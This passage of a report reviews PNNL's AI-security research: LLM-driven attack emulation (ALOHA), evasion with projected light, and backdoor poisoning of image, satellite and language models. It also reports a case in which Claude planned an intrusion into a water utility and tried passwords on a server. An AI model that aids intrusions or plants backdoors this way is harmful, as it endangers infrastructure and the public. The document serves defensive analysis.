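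Substitution may also make the rebuilt attack less faithful to the original. The Conti playbook contained some wrong commands, and Willis said such mistakes can serve as a signature of the group. If ALOHA corrects them, the attack may run better than the original but lack a signature that a detector could look for. To test detection of a particular group, a defender needs a record of every change the model made.

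### Measures still missing for ALOHA

PNNL doesn't appear to have published a technical paper on ALOHA. Its announcement doesn't give a success rate, the total cost, the number of runs or a check of how closely the rebuilt attacks match the originals. It mentions a test in which ALOHA generated a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At Anthropic's list price for Sonnet 4, that much output would cost about $15. Processing the instructions and results as input costs extra, and staff also have to prepare the test environment.

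Choi and colleagues, a team in South Korea, built a similar system and published many of these measures. Their program turns reports of real intrusions into Caldera attacks, runs them and makes up to three rounds of repairs. They tested it on 11 reports averaging 41.5 pages, with five runs per report. Their best overall results came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model than the one in PNNL's test:

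| Measure | ALOHA, water plant | Choi and colleagues, average |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the attack | More than 100 | 27 |
| Total time | 3 hours | 23 minutes |
| Steps that worked at first | Not reported | 69.6% |
| Steps that worked after repairs | Not reported | 84.2% |
| Techniques in the attack that were also in the report | Not reported | 74% |
| Techniques in the report that were also in the attack | Not reported | 52% |
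| Language model cost per report | Not reported | $0.35 |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the attacks and test systems differed. More importantly, the attacks rebuilt from all 11 reports reached their final goals with only about half of the reported techniques. In one case, the program reproduced 19 techniques and left out 35. Some omissions were harmless, because one step achieved what two had in the report. But a company that relied on that exercise could believe it had faced the whole attack when many of its detectors hadn't been tested.

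Performance also depended on the reports. On ten reports from an earlier study, only 33 percent of steps worked at first, and 65 percent worked after repairs. Choi and colleagues had switched off security software such as Windows Defender, so their success rates don't measure how well the attacks would work with those protections on.

Judging ALOHA would require the same figures for its 100-step attack and the number of times a person had to intervene. The most useful figure for a defender would be the number of gaps that the exercise found and a rerun confirmed the plant's staff had closed. PNNL says the next step is for people to test ALOHA on different types of systems.

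### Patch testing and smaller organizations

The team also wants to use ALOHA to test software patches. ALOHA would start from evidence that a program has a vulnerability, build a working attack and run it against the patched version. It could also look for ways around the patch. A successful attack would show that the patch is inadequate, but a failed one wouldn't prove that the patch is sound, because ALOHA might have missed a way in. The researchers haven't reported results for this use.

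Truong told IT Brew that small organizations could benefit most, and Willis said a single IT employee could run an emulation with ALOHA. That employee would still need an isolated copy of the system, which for a water utility means control equipment as well as computers. PNNL had a model plant, but most small utilities don't have one.

Truong said that language models may someday refuse requests to simulate attacks, even from approved users, and that researchers would then have to work with the companies that make the models.

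### Attackers with the same tools

A program that rebuilds attacks for defenders could also rebuild them for criminals, and IT Brew reports that the PNNL team has to consider how to prevent this. The usual argument for developing these programs anyway is that attackers already have capable AI, so withholding such programs would mainly hurt defenders. Willis, who competed in the hacking finals at the most recent DEF CON conference, said every team there used AI to help with its attacks.

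A case in Mexico supports this reply. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several government organizations, including a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. The security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusions, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos reported in *AI in the Breach* (May 2026) that Claude planned much of the intrusion and wrote and improved the attacker's tools, while OpenAI's GPT models analyzed the collected data.

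The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude identified a server linked to the plant's operational technology and judged it a valuable target. Claude then tried many passwords on the server's login page, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

Dragos concludes that the AI sped up well-known techniques but added no new industrial techniques. The AI cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours, much as ALOHA is meant to do for defenders. OpenAI said it had banned the accounts involved and that this kind of data analysis also has legitimate security uses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

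Models have since become much more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

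Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave them extra starting access, and the network had no active defenders. The results therefore don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version, or how the models would perform against an active security team.

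Zero Energy is an office network, but AISI also has an industrial control simulation called Cooling Tower. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

These models found their own attack routes, whereas ALOHA's basic task is to rebuild an attack that someone has already described. A defender who tests only against past attacks could miss a route that a current model would find. PNNL's published test is more than a year old and used a much weaker model, so it is poor evidence of what ALOHA could do now.

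The reply that attackers already have AI is weaker as an argument for publishing the tool. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organizations in several sectors described attackers using automated frameworks "originally designed for red teaming". The agency said the weaknesses weren't new, but that the frameworks and cheap models made attacks faster and less expensive. Publishing another such framework could therefore help attackers who can't build their own.

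Truong would like to make ALOHA open source, but Willis is reluctant to promise it, and PNNL would have to approve the release. The team could share detection rules without releasing the whole program. Truong said defensive tools can generate these rules from the attacks ALOHA creates, and a utility could use them without being able to run the attacks.

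## Testing whether a model can be fooled or corrupted

ALOHA tests the defenses around computers and industrial equipment. PNNL researchers have also attacked machine learning models by altering a trained model's inputs (evasion) and by tampering with its training data (poisoning).

### An attack with projected light

Nichols and Jasper wanted an attack that needed no access to a classifier's digital input and left no mark on the object. They fixed a printed picture of a horse to a wall and pointed a webcam and a projector at it. The projector showed a black grid with one colored square. A search method called differential evolution chose the square's position and color by projecting a set of patterns, checking how confident the classifier was in "horse" for each one, and varying the patterns that worked best.

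The classifier's confidence in "horse" fell from 98 to 22 percent. With a toy car, its confidence in "automobile" fell from 89 to 43 percent and its confidence in "truck" rose to 57 percent, so its answer changed from "automobile" to "truck".

These first trials had no comparison with ordinary light. The researchers then ran a more controlled test with ten toys, one for each category the classifier knew. They steadied the lighting and moved each toy until the classifier recognized it as well as possible. The table gives the average confidence in the right answer:

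| Toy | Room light | Plain white light | Random square | Optimized square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 100% | 15.1% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Cat | 99.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Deer | 99.9% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 47.3% |
| Dog | 99.3% | 51.2% | 48.2% | 38.6% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Truck | 100% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| Car, bird, horse, ship | 100% | About 100% | 100% | 100% |

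Light disrupted six of the ten categories, but the optimized square was clearly the most effective only for the dog. Plain white light was more effective for the cat and the frog.

The averages may understate what the optimized attack could do, because they cover all 200 patterns the search tried, while a real attacker would use only the best. The truck's lowest score was 50.7 percent with an optimized square and 72.9 percent with white light. But the researchers took only 20 pictures with white light, and the lowest of 200 scores will usually be lower than the lowest of 20 by chance alone. A fairer test would project the best pattern 20 more times and compare those scores with the white-light scores.

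Without the white-light condition, readers would have credited the search method with an effect that a lamp could produce. Sensitivity to bright light and vulnerability to a deliberately chosen pattern also need different fixes. A developer might fix the first by adding training pictures taken in varied lighting, but an attacker who keeps adjusting the pattern could find a way around that.

The model was fooled in the horse and car categories in the first trials but not in the second. For the second trials, the researchers replaced the printed horse with a toy and a yellow car with a red one, and changed the lighting. A result for one red car is therefore weak evidence about cars in general.

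### How much of the input an attacker needs

Many evasion studies assume that the attacker can alter every number in a model's input. An intruder in a plant might control only a few sensors. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, a study led by PNNL, let the attacker alter only a randomly chosen part of each image. They found that the attacker's success rate depends on this quantity:

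ε × (*d* / *D*)^(1/*q*)

Here ε is the largest change allowed, *d* is the number of input values the attacker can alter, and *D* is the total number of input values. If ε limits the change to each value separately, *q* is 1. If it limits the overall change, measured as a straight-line distance, *q* is 2.

One of their classifiers took images with 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. To succeed as often as an attacker who controls all of them, an attacker who controls a tenth needs ten times the allowed change if each value has a separate limit, but only √10, or about 3.2, times if the limit is on the overall change.

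A simple linear model shows the same pattern. Suppose a model adds up 1,000 sensor readings, each multiplied by 0.1. Raising every reading by 0.01 raises the total by 1. An attacker who controls only 100 readings has to raise each by 0.1 to get the same result, and an operator is more likely to notice these larger changes.

In the experiments, attacks became much less successful only when the attacker controlled less than about 10 percent of the input values. Protecting half of a model's inputs may therefore help very little. The researchers randomly selected which values the attacker controlled, and an attacker who could pick the most influential ones would probably do better.

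Godfrey and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a success, including those on images the model would have misread anyway. As in the light study, a reader has to compare their success rates with the model's ordinary error rate.

More recent work supports the link between input size and vulnerability. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the average squared change needed to cause an error on one dataset fell about 15-fold as image resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels. Nichols and Jasper had considered their low-resolution classifier an easy target. This result suggests the opposite for digital attacks, but it may not apply to projected ones, because a projector can't adjust each pixel separately. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) compares an image classifier with a spam filter and concludes that developers have to test robustness for each type of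 data, because accuracy on clean data doesn't predict it.

### Planting a backdoor

Truong and colleagues studied a scenario in which a developer trains a model on a large public dataset without knowing that someone has poisoned it, then retrains the model on a smaller, trusted dataset.

In one version, the attacker wants the model to identify any flower as a daisy if the picture has a black square on it. The attacker copies pictures of dandelions, roses, sunflowers and tulips, adds the square to each copy and labels it "daisy". These copies replace some of the real daisy pictures. Each category keeps the same number of pictures, so counting them won't reveal the change.

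The usual poisoning rate in the study was 10 percent of the target category. The flower data had 710 daisies among 4,003 pictures, so replacing 71 daisies poisons 10 percent of the category but only 1.8 percent of the dataset.

To measure success, the researchers added the trigger to new pictures from the other categories and counted how often the model gave the attacker's label. These are the average results for the black square, with CIFAR-10 being a standard set of small pictures in ten categories:

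| Model and dataset | Attack success | After clean retraining | Accuracy on clean pictures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, flowers | 75% | 8% | 88% / 89% |
| NasNet, flowers | 65% | 18% | 87% / 87% |
| NasNet-Mobile, flowers | 33% | 5% | 83% / 81% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 74% | 4% | 74% / 74% |
| NasNet, CIFAR-10 | 74% | 9% | 93% / 93% |
| NasNet-Mobile, CIFAR-10 | 67% | 5% | 87% / 86% |

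With the same number of poisoned pictures, ResNet-50's backdoor on the flower data worked 72 percent of the time when the pictures came from several categories and 54 percent when they came from one. The researchers suggest that variety helps the model learn that only the square determines the label.

### Why accuracy checks miss a backdoor

An ordinary accuracy test uses pictures without the trigger, so it never activates the backdoor. The model has learned to recognize flowers and, separately, to label a picture "daisy" when the square is present.

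Testing on pictures held back from the poisoned dataset doesn't help much either. If 1.8 percent of them contain the trigger, the backdoor can change the score by at most 1.8 points. It may even raise the score, because those pictures carry the attacker's labels and predictions that match them count as correct. On the flower data, ResNet-50 scored 89 percent on poisoned test pictures and 88 percent on clean ones.

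The same problem makes it hard to confirm a repair. Retraining ResNet-50 cut the attack's success rate from 75 to 8 percent but barely changed the model's accuracy. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the drop in the attack's success. One option is to plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and check whether the planned retraining removes it, although the attacker's backdoor could be harder to remove.

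### What retraining leaves behind

Some of the attack's remaining success is probably ordinary model error. If a flower model is 89 percent accurate and spreads its mistakes evenly over the four wrong labels, it will choose each wrong label about 3 percent of the time. NasNet-Mobile's remaining 5 percent is close to this, but NasNet's 18 percent is well above it. This estimate is rough because the main results include no unpoisoned model for comparison.

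Truong and colleagues conclude that a few rounds of retraining on clean data can make backdoors ineffective. In their tests, however, retraining sometimes failed when the trigger was a strong pattern covering the whole picture, such as light and dark waves. A person could easily see such a pattern, but few developers look through every picture in a large dataset. The researchers therefore recommend checking for obvious alterations as well as retraining.

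They also tried adding penalties during training to change how the model represents pictures internally. The best penalty, soft nearest neighbors loss, cut the average attack success rate from 82 to 51 percent with little loss of accuracy. Results varied widely between runs, and a 51 percent success rate is still a serious problem.

### Poisoned satellite images

*Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations* (Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) describes another PNNL experiment with poisoning. The models label each pixel of a satellite image as building, foliage, water or another surface. Some used ordinary color, some used near-infrared light, and some used both. The researchers poisoned 10 percent of all training images, compared with 1.8 percent in the daisy example.

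Two of the attacks used a black line or square as a trigger and changed labels so that the model would mistake foliage for buildings. They succeeded on 92 to 94 percent of the targeted pixels. A third attack kept the original labels but covered buildings in the training images with a foliage texture, much like a roof garden. It later inserted that texture elsewhere, and the models labeled 89 to 91 percent of the inserted pixels as buildings.

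This texture attack is harder to detect because every label still matches what was originally there. The poisoned models also scored nearly normally on clean images. With the line and square, scores on clean images rose, from 0.76 to 0.84 for the color model on a scale where 1 is perfect. A developer might take this for an improvement. The rise is strange because wrong labels shouldn't make a model better, and Bishoff and colleagues don't explain it. It probably isn't due to chance, since scores of models trained from different starting points varied by only about 0.002.

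The researchers also conclude that combining color with near-infrared makes a model easier to poison. The evidence for this is weak because the differences were mostly around one percentage point, and one of the combined models tied for the lowest attack success in the square attack.

The extra sensor was more useful in bad weather. Simulated snow cut the color model's score from 0.76 to 0.46, while the best combined model fell from 0.77 to 0.65. Snow reduced the color model's overall score more than the line attack did, so an operator who tests only for deliberate attacks could miss a larger and more common source of error.

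### Poisoning of language models

The percentage of training data that is poisoned may be a poor guide to the danger for larger models. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, but it took about the same number of poisoned documents to plant the backdoor. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the study doesn't establish how many documents a more harmful backdoor would take.

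If this pattern holds for other models, adding clean data won't dilute an attack in the way the percentages suggest. Truong and colleagues tested retraining on much smaller image classifiers, so the same repair may not work on a language model.

PNNL (2024) reports that it was also one of ten national laboratories in the initial Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a federal effort to test models before their release for potential harm to the public and national security.

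### Models that run the power grid

Power companies predict demand with models that depend on outside data. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from the University of Texas at Austin and the Air Force Research Laboratory, reviews attacks on such models. It describes one study in which changing temperature data by as little as one degree could cause large errors in forecast demand. Overestimating demand can lead operators to start generators they don't need, while underestimating it can leave the grid short of electricity and force them to cut off customers.

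Agah and colleagues found much more research on evasion than on poisoning, which they attribute to a common assumption that training is secure. That assumption is doubtful for a grid model, which needs frequent updates as weather and renewable power change. Each update gives an attacker another chance to insert false data. Truong and colleagues' repair, retraining on recent readings, carries the same risk and helps only if someone can confirm that the readings are genuine.

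### Advice to infrastructure operators

PNNL researchers have also tried to influence the field's terminology. In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US technical standards, released a white paper on adversarial machine learning. Nine PNNL researchers submitted comments asking NIST to cover the whole field of secure AI, according to PNNL's *Guiding Artificial Intelligence Terminology Standards* (2023). Luke Richards, their first author, said shared terms could provide a foundation for testing. The March 2025 edition, NIST (2025), still describes its aim as a common language for adversarial machine learning.

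PNNL's experiments illustrate the need for common terms. In the backdoor study, "success" is the share of triggered pictures that the model gives the attacker's label. In the satellite study it is a share of pixels, and in the study of partial control it is any wrong answer. The success rates are therefore not directly comparable.

Richards and DeCillis also contributed to *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the report from the CSET workshop. Richards had warned of leaks between office and control networks, but the report describes two other possible leaks. An outside AI company may store a utility's data, and an employee may paste sensitive details into a chatbot. The report treats the link between networks as a separate problem. Firewalls normally keep the two networks apart, and an AI system that spans both gives attackers more ways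 in.

Small utilities have trouble with data as well as staff. Their equipment is often old or custom-built and may produce no digital records, and a model trained on one plant may not work on another. Crichton and colleagues recommend that larger organizations share people and knowledge with smaller ones, as electric companies already do in cyber emergencies. They also note that testing a model that controls physical equipment can be too expensive or impossible. PNNL's miniature plants could help with such testing, but the image and satellite experiments didn't use them.

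The most detailed advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance by CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in total. The agencies advise operators to test AI on separate equipment first, keep people involved in important decisions and be able to return to manual or conventional control. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

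The agencies also prefer systems that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way back in. This would make it harder for an intruder to use a compromised AI system to reach the plant. It wouldn't stop someone inside the plant from sending the model false readings.

### Evidence behind the advice

The experiments support some of these recommendations better than others:

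| Recommendation | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test AI away from working equipment first | CISA | Experiments found failures that ordinary accuracy scores missed, though in image models |
| Plan for altered inputs and poisoned data | CISA | Direct experimental support in image models, and studies by others of power grid models |
| Tell customers where training data came from | Crichton and colleagues | Experiments show the danger of poisoned data, but didn't test whether disclosure reduces it |
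| Keep a person involved in decisions | CISA | Expert judgment; the experiments had no human operators |
| Send data one way out of the control network | CISA | Established security practice that the experiments didn't test |
| Be cautious about AI that spans office and control networks | Crichton and colleagues | Expert judgment |
| Help small utilities with staff and knowledge | Crichton and colleagues | Experience of workshop participants |
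| Define terms for secure AI as a whole | PNNL | Expert judgment, with some support from the inconsistent measures of success |

Expert judgment can be a good reason to act, especially where an experiment would endanger a working plant, but some of this advice could be tested safely. In a simulated control room, researchers could give operators a model with a planted backdoor and record how often the operators notice its bad recommendations.

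Facilities for such work exist. Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, reports that Idaho National Laboratory launched a program in 2025 to find the risks of AI in grid management. In May 2026, PNNL (2026) announced a project to study how advanced AI could help secure the grid, starting in its simulated control room.
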